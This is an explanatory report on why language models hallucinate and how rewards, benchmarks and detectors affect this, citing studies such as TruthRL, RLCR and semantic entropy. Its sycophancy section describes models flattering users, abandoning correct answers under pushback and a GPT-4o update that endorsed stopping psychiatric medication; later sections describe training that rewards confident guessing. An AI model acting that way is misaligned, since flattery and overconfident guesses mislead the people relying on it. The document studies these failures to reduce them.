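Reward models have the same weakness. Kang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B as a reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5, which often mentioned things Llama did not know. The reward model learned that unfamiliar claims tend to earn high scores, so it greatly overrated unfamiliar answers. They trained a second reward model on Llama's own answers, whose unfamiliar claims were mostly false. Reinforcement learning with the first reward model produced biographies in which 53 percent of the claims were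 true and plot summaries in which 54 percent were. With the second, those figures rose to 64 and 80 percent. Both reward models were trained on scores from an automated fact checker, so the difference came from whose answers they had learned to judge.

People also tend to prefer answers that take their side. When a model validated participants in experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2025), they rated its responses higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The team also tested 11 models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time, according to *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, The Decoder's article on the version published in *Science*. A more neutral tone did not reduce the effect on participants, which suggests that the agreement mattered more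 than the warm wording. Because the participants were ordinary users discussing personal conflicts, these results are better evidence about feedback from users than about feedback from trained raters with instructions.

### How post-training affects calibration

The loss of calibration that OpenAI measured in GPT-4 after post-training can occur even when the rewards are perfectly accurate. For example, a calibrated base model might give one date a probability of 70 percent and another 30 percent. Sampling from these probabilities gives the right answer 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while always giving the first date is right 70 percent of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the first date's probability towards 100 percent. The model is then right more often, but its probabilities greatly overstate its chance of being right.

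Rewards based on human preferences may sharpen the probabilities in the same way without improving the answers, since a rater may favour the more plausible of two wrong dates. In both cases the output probabilities become a worse guide to accuracy. The model's internal activations may still contain information about its uncertainty.

Outsiders can rarely repeat OpenAI's measurement on a current commercial model because developers seldom release the base version for comparison. Finished models such as Gemini 4 Carbon show that post-training does not always lead to constant guessing, but a model that often declines to answer can still be badly calibrated on the questions it does answer.

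### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. A sycophantic model may repeat a user's mistake, drop a correct answer when the user objects, or praise poor work. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models respond to challenges, reviews earlier research that found sycophancy across commercial assistants and traced it partly to human judgements that reward agreement.

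Preference training may not be the only cause of sycophancy. The forum post *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size* discusses a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic, in which sycophancy grew sharply with model size and was present before any reinforcement learning. The post disputes this for OpenAI's base models. If some base models are sycophantic, they may have learned it from conversations in the training text, where people often reply to those who share their views. In that case, better raters would remove only part of the problem.

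An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a clear case of preference training going wrong in a released product. OpenAI finished rolling it out on 25 April 2025, and users soon reported that it praised trivial messages and endorsed dangerous decisions, including one user's decision to stop taking prescribed psychiatric medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it said had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy. Some internal testers had raised concerns before the launch. In a follow-up post, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems as grounds for blocking a launch (quoted in Willison, 2025).

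In their November 2026 retest on newer models, Queen and Zou classed six of eleven findings about sycophancy and deception as expired, including the finding that models abandon correct answers when a user challenges them. But the models' tendency to match their praise to the user's preference was stronger than in the original study. One possible reason is that developers can automatically check factual answers against an answer key, which makes it easy to penalise a model for giving way, but have no such key for the quality of a user's poem.

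Other results from the same autumn suggest that models still give way to users. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reported on a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established scientific facts when users pushed back. In *Not One Belief*, models also replaced correct answers with wrong ones when challenged without new information. They did not correct answers that were wrong to begin with when they were challenged this way or simply asked again, so "Are you sure?" is a poor way to check an answer.

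These findings are compatible with Queen and Zou's, since an expired effect can remain strong in individual models. The effect also depends on how the user challenges the model. *Not One Belief* separates a user's disagreement from the particular wrong answer the user proposes, and finds that the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions. A model may therefore keep its answer when told "I think you're wrong" but change it when asked "Isn't it 1962?". This looks more like the tendency of models to use whatever answer appears in the prompt than like deference.

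Different measures of sycophancy can also give opposite results for the same model. SycEval, which tests whether models give way to factual rebuttals, ranked Gemini the most sycophantic model it covered, while ELEPHANT, which tests how readily models validate a person's behaviour and self-image, ranked it the least. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measured whether models give more reasons for a user's position than against it. Every model did, and the slight upward trend since 2024 was not statistically significant.

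### Changing what post-training rewards

One remedy is to instruct raters to look up factual claims, to prefer an admission of ignorance to an error, and to disregard whether they agree with an answer. The evidence that this works is mostly indirect. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic examined the company's preference data and found that raters sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a truthful one. Better instructions might reduce this, but they cannot help with claims that raters have no time or means to check.

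Developers can also score honesty separately and add it to the preference reward:

total reward = preference reward + λ × honesty score

The weight λ must be large enough for the honesty term to outweigh the preference for agreement. In the example with the 60 percent preference, training favours the accurate answer only if the honesty term favours it by more than 0.41. The GPT-4o episode illustrates the danger of too little weight. By OpenAI's account, adding a signal based on user feedback was enough to weaken a restraint on sycophancy that had been working. Kang and colleagues' results are better evidence that a separate score for factual accuracy can help, provided that the judge does not score claims it cannot verify too highly. Later methods go further and build the training preferences from individually checked claims.

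A third approach is to write the priorities down. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks a wrong answer below no answer. In its equivalent document, Anthropic writes that Claude should be "diplomatically honest rather than dishonestly diplomatic". Raters and grading models can apply such rules consistently, and outsiders can compare a model's behaviour with them. But a rule affects a model only through the examples and scores that developers derive from it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released after publishing this ranking, still had a high hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, scored 70 to 85 percent lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. However, Anthropic was measuring its own product, and the result does not show how much the written rules contributed.

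The evidence for training on examples of disagreement is more direct. *Not One Belief* cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on simple artificial examples made models less likely to accept users' false claims. A model trained this way may also reject true ones. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) investigates whether giving way to a user relies on some of the same mechanisms as taking account of new information in a prompt. For example, a model whose training text names Keir Starmer as prime minister should change its answer when a user points out that Andy Burnham has taken over. Training and tests therefore need to include true corrections as well as false ones, or a model that ignores every objection will get the best score.

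## Rewards and benchmarks that pay for guessing, and alternatives that do not

When a question has a known answer, a program or another model can check a response against an answer key, so developers don't need to ask people which response they prefer. Developers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning and to compare finished models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The usual rule gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know".

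### When a guess is worth making

Suppose a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right. Under the usual rule, guessing has an expected score of *p* and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Even a random guess at an unknown birthday scores 1/365 on average. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best response when one of a finite list of answers must be right, because at least one of them has a chance above zero.

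A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs *L* points, then:

expected score for guessing = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is higher than the correctness threshold, *t*:

*t* = *L* / (1 + *L*)

The table applies the formula to a model whose guess is 60 percent likely to be right.

| Penalty *L* | Correctness threshold | Expected score for guessing | Better choice |
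|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% | 0.6 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Answer |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

A reward for abstaining can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, then subtracting *t* from each score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1, 0 and −*L*, where *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). The best choices are therefore the same whether a test deducts three points for an error or awards three-quarters of a point for abstaining.

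The net score of AA-Omniscience corresponds to a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess is more than 50% likely to be right, which is a low threshold for a question about a drug dose.

### What rewards for right answers did to reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and developers train it to do this largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common algorithm called GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same question, and the algorithm compares their rewards:

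advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and any other response earns 0, the average reward is 1/8, so the abstentions and the wrong answers have the same negative advantage. If the group contains no right answer, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Under these rewards, training can therefore make an abstention less likely when another response in the group is right, but can never make it more likely.

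OpenAI's reasoning models from early 2025 rarely abstained, as one would expect if training and benchmarks reward guessing. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent incorrectly, and abstained on 1 percent, according to figures that Kalai and colleagues published that September. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the larger o3 was wrong 33 percent of the time on average across four other sets of questions, and almost never abstained.

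These figures alone don't show that reasoning training was the cause, and a model can evidently learn to reason without learning to guess at every opportunity. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini, a later reasoning model, answered 22 percent of the SimpleQA questions correctly and 26 percent incorrectly, and abstained on the other 52 percent.

Evidence about the cause requires comparing the same model before and after training. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then tested them on unanswerable questions, instructing them to reply "I don't know" where appropriate. They made some of these questions by having OpenAI's o3-mini remove information from ordinary problems or make it vague.

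In one example, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the remaining numbers average 35 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number is 7. Without that information, the numbers could also run from 27 to 44, in which case the erased number is 37. A model trained in the standard way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

Training reduced the refusal rate of all four models on all three sets of unanswerable questions. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30 percent of unanswerable maths word problems before training and 8 percent afterwards. Shi and colleagues call this drop the "hallucination tax". The relative drop is large, but the models rarely refused such questions even before training.

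They reduced the tax by replacing a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table compares refusal rates after training with and without this change.

| Model | Unanswerable maths problems (human-written) | Unanswerable factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% |
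| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% |

Accuracy on ordinary maths problems mostly fell by 0 to 5 percentage points, but by as much as 10 points on a set of 40 competition problems. Raising the share of unanswerable problems to half made the smallest model refuse too, but lowered accuracy further.

The results on factual questions are harder to interpret because all the answerable questions in the tests were mathematical, so the models may have learned to refuse factual questions in general. The models also earned no reward for declining an answerable problem, even one far beyond their ability. This trained them to recognise questions with no answer, but guessing was still the best policy on answerable questions they couldn't solve. Shi and colleagues also checked by hand a sample of the problems o3-mini had altered, and found that about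 13 percent were not properly unanswerable.

Some models from 2026 were still highly accurate but guessed often. The website Live in the Future reported that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April, had the highest accuracy yet on AA-Omniscience, 57 percent, but also a hallucination rate of nearly 90 percent. That would mean it answered almost 40 percent of all the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon later reached a similar accuracy on a revised version of the test with a far lower hallucination rate. Developers disclose too little about these models' training to show how much of the difference comes from the rewards.

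### Rewarding abstention more than error

Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, changed only the reward. In their method, TruthRL, a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. In the earlier group of eight responses, with one right answer, three abstentions and four wrong answers, the average reward is −3/8. An abstention's reward of 0 is above that average, so training makes abstentions more likely. If four answers were right and one wrong, the average would be +3/8 and training would make abstentions less likely.

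Training therefore makes abstaining more likely exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group. This applies the 50 percent threshold for *L* = 1 without an estimate of the model's confidence.

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. The table gives the average results, in percent, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The last column is calculated from the other two.

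| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| **With documents** | | | |
| Before training | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

The right-or-wrong reward eliminated almost all abstentions. Without documents, this added about five right answers and ten wrong ones per hundred questions. This is clearer evidence than the comparison of OpenAI's products, because these models differ only in their training.

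Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, the three-valued reward lowered accuracy by 5.7 points without documents and 7.8 points with them, but it reduced errors by far more. It is the better choice if the harm of a wrong answer is more than about 0.13 times the benefit of a right one without documents, or 0.27 times with them. The trade-off was worse for the other model in the main test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Without documents, its accuracy fell from 22.7 percent before training to 18.6 percent, though its wrong answers fell from 61.4 to 12.9 percent.

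TruthRL also did better than refusal tuning. After refusal tuning on CRAG, a model declined 91 percent of a set of grade-school maths problems, most of which it could solve before. When trained with TruthRL instead, it declined under 3 percent and solved slightly more than before training. This is probably because TruthRL keeps comparing abstentions with the model's current answers, while the labels in refusal tuning stay fixed.

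The reward of 0 for abstaining looks arbitrary, so Wei and colleagues also tried −0.5 and 0.5. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, a reward of *a* for abstaining sets the confidence threshold for answering at (1 + *a*)/2. The table shows the results for Llama on CRAG with documents. The thresholds, accuracy figures and scores for *L* = 3 were calculated for this report.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 3 |
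|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they measure success with a penalty of 1 for each error. With a penalty of 3, a reward of 0.5 is best. Both results agree with the formula for the threshold. They also show that the method is limited, because training fixes one threshold for all users and questions.

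The method also depends on the grader. Wei and colleagues normally had a language model judge the answers. When they used a simple matching rule instead, the trained model abstained on nearly everything and gave almost no right answers. The matching rule presumably rejected correct answers that were worded unexpectedly, which reduced the reward for answering relative to abstaining.

The benefit was smaller for larger models. For Llama 3.3 70B, training reduced the average share of wrong answers from 28.6 to 21.0 percent and left accuracy about the same. Wei and colleagues did not apply the method to models as large as the leading commercial ones.

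### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of making the model choose between answering and abstaining, developers can have it state how confident it is and reward it for being accurate about that. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their version RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is:

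reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

Here *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since the 1950s. A right answer with 90 percent confidence gets a reward of 0.99, and a wrong one gets −0.81. At 50 percent confidence, the rewards are 0.75 and −0.25.

If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is:

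*p* − *p*(1 − *q*)² − (1 − *p*)*q*²

The slope of this expression with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance of being right. At *q* = *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers and stating zero confidence in them. Damani and colleagues show that replacing the Brier term with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, can bring this problem back because the penalty has no upper limit. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being correct, stated with 50 percent confidence, then has an expected reward of about −0.19, while an obviously wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0.

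In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. They measured calibration error as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, without squaring the gap.

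| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR lowered accuracy by about one point on HotpotQA and did not lower it on the other sets. The model trained on right-or-wrong rewards was wrong 37 percent of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, so its stated confidence must have been almost complete for nearly every answer. A reader could not have used that confidence to tell which answers to doubt. With RLCR, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

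Training on maths problems gave similar results. Accuracy was almost the same as with the right-or-wrong reward (72.7 against 72.9 percent), and the calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. But RLCR was 1.6 points less accurate on other subjects.

The RLCR reward reduced calibration error more than the model's written analysis of its uncertainty did. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to write such an analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09.

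A model trained with RLCR always answers and states its confidence, so the reader or the software around it has to decide which answers to accept. This is an advantage over TruthRL, because a pharmacist and a quiz player can apply different confidence thresholds to the same model. But the stated confidence has to be accurate, and an average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar subjects is still high. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a user who accepts answers given with 75 percent confidence should break even. If only 54 percent of those answers are right, the user loses an average of 0.84 points per answer.

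Several papers from 2026 try to correct weaknesses in this reward. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), on tool-using models, points out that right and wrong answers both earn 0 when given with zero confidence. The reward may therefore give a model little incentive to answer correctly when its confidence is low. Giving the Brier term a weight of one-third fixes this, because every right answer then earns at least two-thirds of a point and no wrong answer earns more than zero. The paper also proposes a reward with separate confidence terms for right and wrong answers, which guarantees a gap between their rewards.

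Another weakness comes from the training algorithm. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the model learns only from confidence values it produces during training. If it always states confidence between 90 and 100 percent, GRPO can favour 90 over 100 but cannot reward 40, because no response states it. *RL-ARC* (2026) considers more of the model's output, including confidence expressed during its reasoning as well as at the end.

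*Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) moves further from the original formula by adding rewards for coverage at set risk tolerances, meaning the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate within the tolerance. Coverage is closer to what someone deploying a model wants to know. The paper keeps the Brier term partly for stability early in training, but reports that removing it makes little difference or even helps.

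### Benchmarks as a selection objective

Better rewards help little if developers then choose between models by accuracy alone. They also use benchmark scores to make decisions about training data, architectures and algorithms, so a benchmark can encourage guessing even if nobody trains on its questions. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks on four public leaderboards and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points out of 10, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

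They also compared o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. With no instruction about guessing, GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0 percent of the questions and o4-mini on 20.6 percent. A developer looking only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini, although it was wrong on 76.8 percent and GPT-5-mini on only 20.8 percent. With an instruction in the question to guess because only right answers counted, GPT-5-mini was right on 21.8 percent and o4-mini on 20.2 percent, which shows that GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the first test came from abstaining.

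Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", in which each question states how the grader will score errors and abstentions. For example, the prompt might add that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer −1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50 percent likely to be right. This is more precise than telling a model to answer if it knows. In their 2025 preprint, they had told an open model to give Adam Kalai's birthday if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

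### Testing open rubrics

To test the proposal, Kalai and colleagues considered a developer deciding whether to adopt a simple filter against hallucination. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the filter returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know".

In February 2026, they ran four commercial reasoning models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with and without the filter. Each cell in the table gives the average score without the filter, followed by the score with it.

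| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | *L* = 1, no rubric stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | *L* = 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

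The filter lowered every model's accuracy, but it removed many more wrong answers than right ones. GPT-5's share of wrong answers (the first column minus the second) fell from 44 to 14 percent, while its accuracy fell by 7 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share of wrong answers fell from 28 to 9 percent and accuracy fell by 10 points. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore reject the filter, even though anyone who cares about errors should want it.

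With the rubric stated, the filter improved the scores of all four models. At *L* = 1, however, most of this benefit comes from the penalty itself rather than from stating it. The filter also helped all four models when the grader applied the penalty without mentioning it in the question. Stating the penalty raised GPT-5's score only from 0.28 to 0.30 with the filter. Without the filter, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.18 because GPT-5 abstained more often.

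Accuracy rose with a stated rubric because Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers, instead of abstaining, when the question said that errors carried no penalty. A filter that only replaces answers with abstentions cannot raise accuracy. This is a fair use of the stated rule, because the software can change its method to suit the penalty, but the third column therefore tests a different procedure from the other three.

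Stating a high penalty did not make the models cautious enough. They generally abstained more often as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the filter, which is worse than declining every question. A model that answered only when its chance of being right exceeded the threshold would have scored above zero, so the models must have overestimated their chances or failed to act on a better estimate.

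The experiment shows which choice each scoring rule would favour, but Kalai and colleagues did not train models on open rubrics or observe developers choosing between them. Other things besides leaderboards also influence developers. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than its predecessor, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score.

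### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues note that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A test that does not tell the model how answers are scored is therefore closer to ordinary use, and can be used to check whether the model can estimate how serious an error would be without being told. A developer could make ordinary use more like a test with a stated threshold by adding a default threshold to the instructions that accompany every user's question, with a stricter one for medical products. But someone still has to choose the threshold, and a single threshold may not suit a conversation that includes both a trivia question and a question about a drug.

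Another risk is that a model trained on prompts that mention penalties will abstain correctly on those prompts but keep guessing when a user simply asks a question. Evaluators can test for this by comparing scores with and without the stated penalty. In the SimpleQA experiment, the gap for GPT-5 without the filter was 13 points at *L* = 1, which suggests that it could already abstain more sensibly than it did by default.

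Kalai and colleagues argue against keeping accuracy as the main score and reporting hallucination or calibration separately, because a few separate tests have little influence beside hundreds of benchmarks that favour guessing. They also argue that calibration error is the wrong substitute. A model that gives only wrong answers, each with 0 percent confidence, has no calibration error, but it will still mislead a user who ignores the warnings. A model that is always right but always states 0 percent confidence has the largest possible calibration error, although it never hallucinates. These examples are a good reason not to use calibration error alone, but reporting it together with accuracy would show what is wrong with each model.

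Small models may also be able to follow a stated threshold. In their 2025 announcement, Kalai and colleagues argue that a small model can sometimes identify its limits more easily than a larger one. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in the language, while a model with some ability has to assess whether it can answer correctly. Wei and colleagues' results support the view that small models can learn to abstain. TruthRL reduced the share of wrong answers from Llama 3.2 3B on CRAG from 45.1 to 21.5 percent, a larger drop than for the 32-billion-parameter model they tested.

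Some answers, such as "I would guess 1962, but I'm not sure", do not fit the categories of right, wrong and abstaining. Hedged answers like this give the user more information than a bare date or a refusal, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring has no place for them. Long answers are even harder to score, because one can contain 20 true claims and two false ones, and a single score for the whole answer does not show the model which claims it should have left out.

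## Detecting when a model does not know

A model trained to abstain, or software that withholds a model's answers, needs some sign that an answer is likely to be wrong. That sign may come from the model's output, if repeated answers to the same question disagree, or from its activations, the vectors it computes as it processes text.

### Comparing several answers

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it will probably give a different date each time it is asked. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used this observation to develop a measure for detecting errors that vary by chance. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might say KRAS G12C (correct) on one attempt and KRAS G12D on the next.

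The software first samples ten answers to the same question. It then groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Florence" and "She was born in Florence" therefore belong together. A second language model, GPT-3.5 in the main experiments, judges whether one answer implies another. If *p* is the share of the answers in a group, then:

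semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

The sum runs over the groups. Another version also uses the probabilities the model gave to each answer, but it performs about the same.

| How ten answers divide | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| 7 Florence, 2 Bologna, 1 Siena | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
| Ten different cities | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

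Without the grouping step, a model that named Florence in ten differently worded sentences would look as uncertain as one that named ten different cities. But the grouping can be too strict. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The software treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

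Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. They report AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy without grouping averaged 0.69. A classifier trained on the models' activations also averaged 0.69, and it did worse on questions from a different set than the one it was trained on. Semantic entropy needs no training examples, so it does not have this problem.

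A long answer is first split into single claims, because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. A model then writes questions that each claim would answer, and the software samples new answers to those questions and compares them with the claim. In a test on 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this worked better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

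### Errors that stay the same

The formula does not measure whether an answer is true. If a model learned an outdated drug dose from hundreds of copied web pages, it may give that dose ten times out of ten, and the semantic entropy will be zero. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not cover such errors.

Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest measuring calibration error, which can show that a model is overconfident in general but not which of its answers are confident mistakes. They also describe asking the same question in different words. In their example, a model gives a company's second-quarter profit as $3.7 billion under one wording and $4.1 billion under another. Rephrasing would catch errors that depend on the wording, but not an error the model makes under every wording.

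Post-training could make the problem worse. If rewards for right answers teach a model to always give its most probable date, its answers will agree whether or not the date is right. The tests of semantic entropy used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence of how large this effect is now. Kalai and colleagues more recently tested a filter that compares two answers to the same question. About a third of the wrong answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro came up both times (calculated from their scores), so the comparison still caught most of them.

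Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, examined the similarity of answers in more detail. They sampled 150 answers to each of 200 questions from ten open base models with up to 32 billion parameters, and converted each answer into a vector representing its meaning. The vectors for wrong answers were more spread out than those for right ones. After a person labelled 30 to 50 answers to a question as right or wrong, software could classify the rest with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) above 90 percent.

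That is useful for building datasets but little help to a user, because anyone who can label 30 answers to a question already knows the answer. The study also left out questions that a model never got right, which probably include most of the consistent errors.

Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one, and the software still has to compare them. Researchers have therefore trained small classifiers to predict semantic entropy from a model's activations as it generates a single answer. These classifiers need less computation but are somewhat less accurate.

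### Familiar names

A model's activations can contain information about whether it recognises the subject of a question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises the company's research into the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that newer ones have since replaced. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how the features affect one another.

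*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when a user asks a question, features favouring a reply such as "I can't answer that" are active by default, which the researchers had not expected. The model answers only when something inhibits these features. For example, a question about Michael Jordan activates features for familiar names, which suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model answers. A made-up name does not activate the familiar-name features, so the model declines.

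The mechanism fails when the model recognizes a name but lacks the requested fact. A review of the full paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the detail the user wants, and the model may then give a plausible but false answer. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* concludes that a model may give false information about well-known people while declining questions about obscure ones.

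This seems to happen because recognising a name and recalling a fact about it are separate processes. A person's name can appear in thousands of documents, only one of which gives their birthday. The signal depends mostly on the name, when ideally it would depend on the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Google's small open model Gemma 2 2B and showed that changing them affects whether the model answers. A later experiment, described in the forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, shows that familiarity has little to do with accuracy. When prompted in Arabic, the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and changing the familiarity features affected this wrong answer in the same way as a right one.

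This account fits particular examples well, but nobody has shown what share of hallucinations it explains. Elsewhere in the paper, published on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers note that their method of tracing active features generally cannot explain why other features stayed inactive, which is often what one wants to know when a model fails to decline.

### Probes that flag invented details

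A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a model's activations. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates, citations and other specific details while a model is still writing.

Open models first wrote long answers to thousands of prompts on subjects such as medicine, law and history, with instructions to include as many specific details as possible. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the details, searched the web for each one and labelled it as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Details with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated.

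These labels contain a fair number of errors. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84 percent. In a separate test, the team planted 904 errors in text based on Wikipedia. The labelling system found 81 percent of them, but also flagged 16 percent of the unchanged details.

The simplest probe computes a score for each token:

score = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the token's vector near the top of the model, and training adjusts the weights *w* and the number *b*. σ again keeps the score between 0 and 1. A detail gets the highest score of any of its tokens, because an error may lie in only one of them, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002". A stronger version of the probe also trains small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, in the layers below.

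The table gives the AUC for Llama 3.3 70B. Obeso and colleagues did not train the probes on any HealthBench medical conversations or MATH problems.

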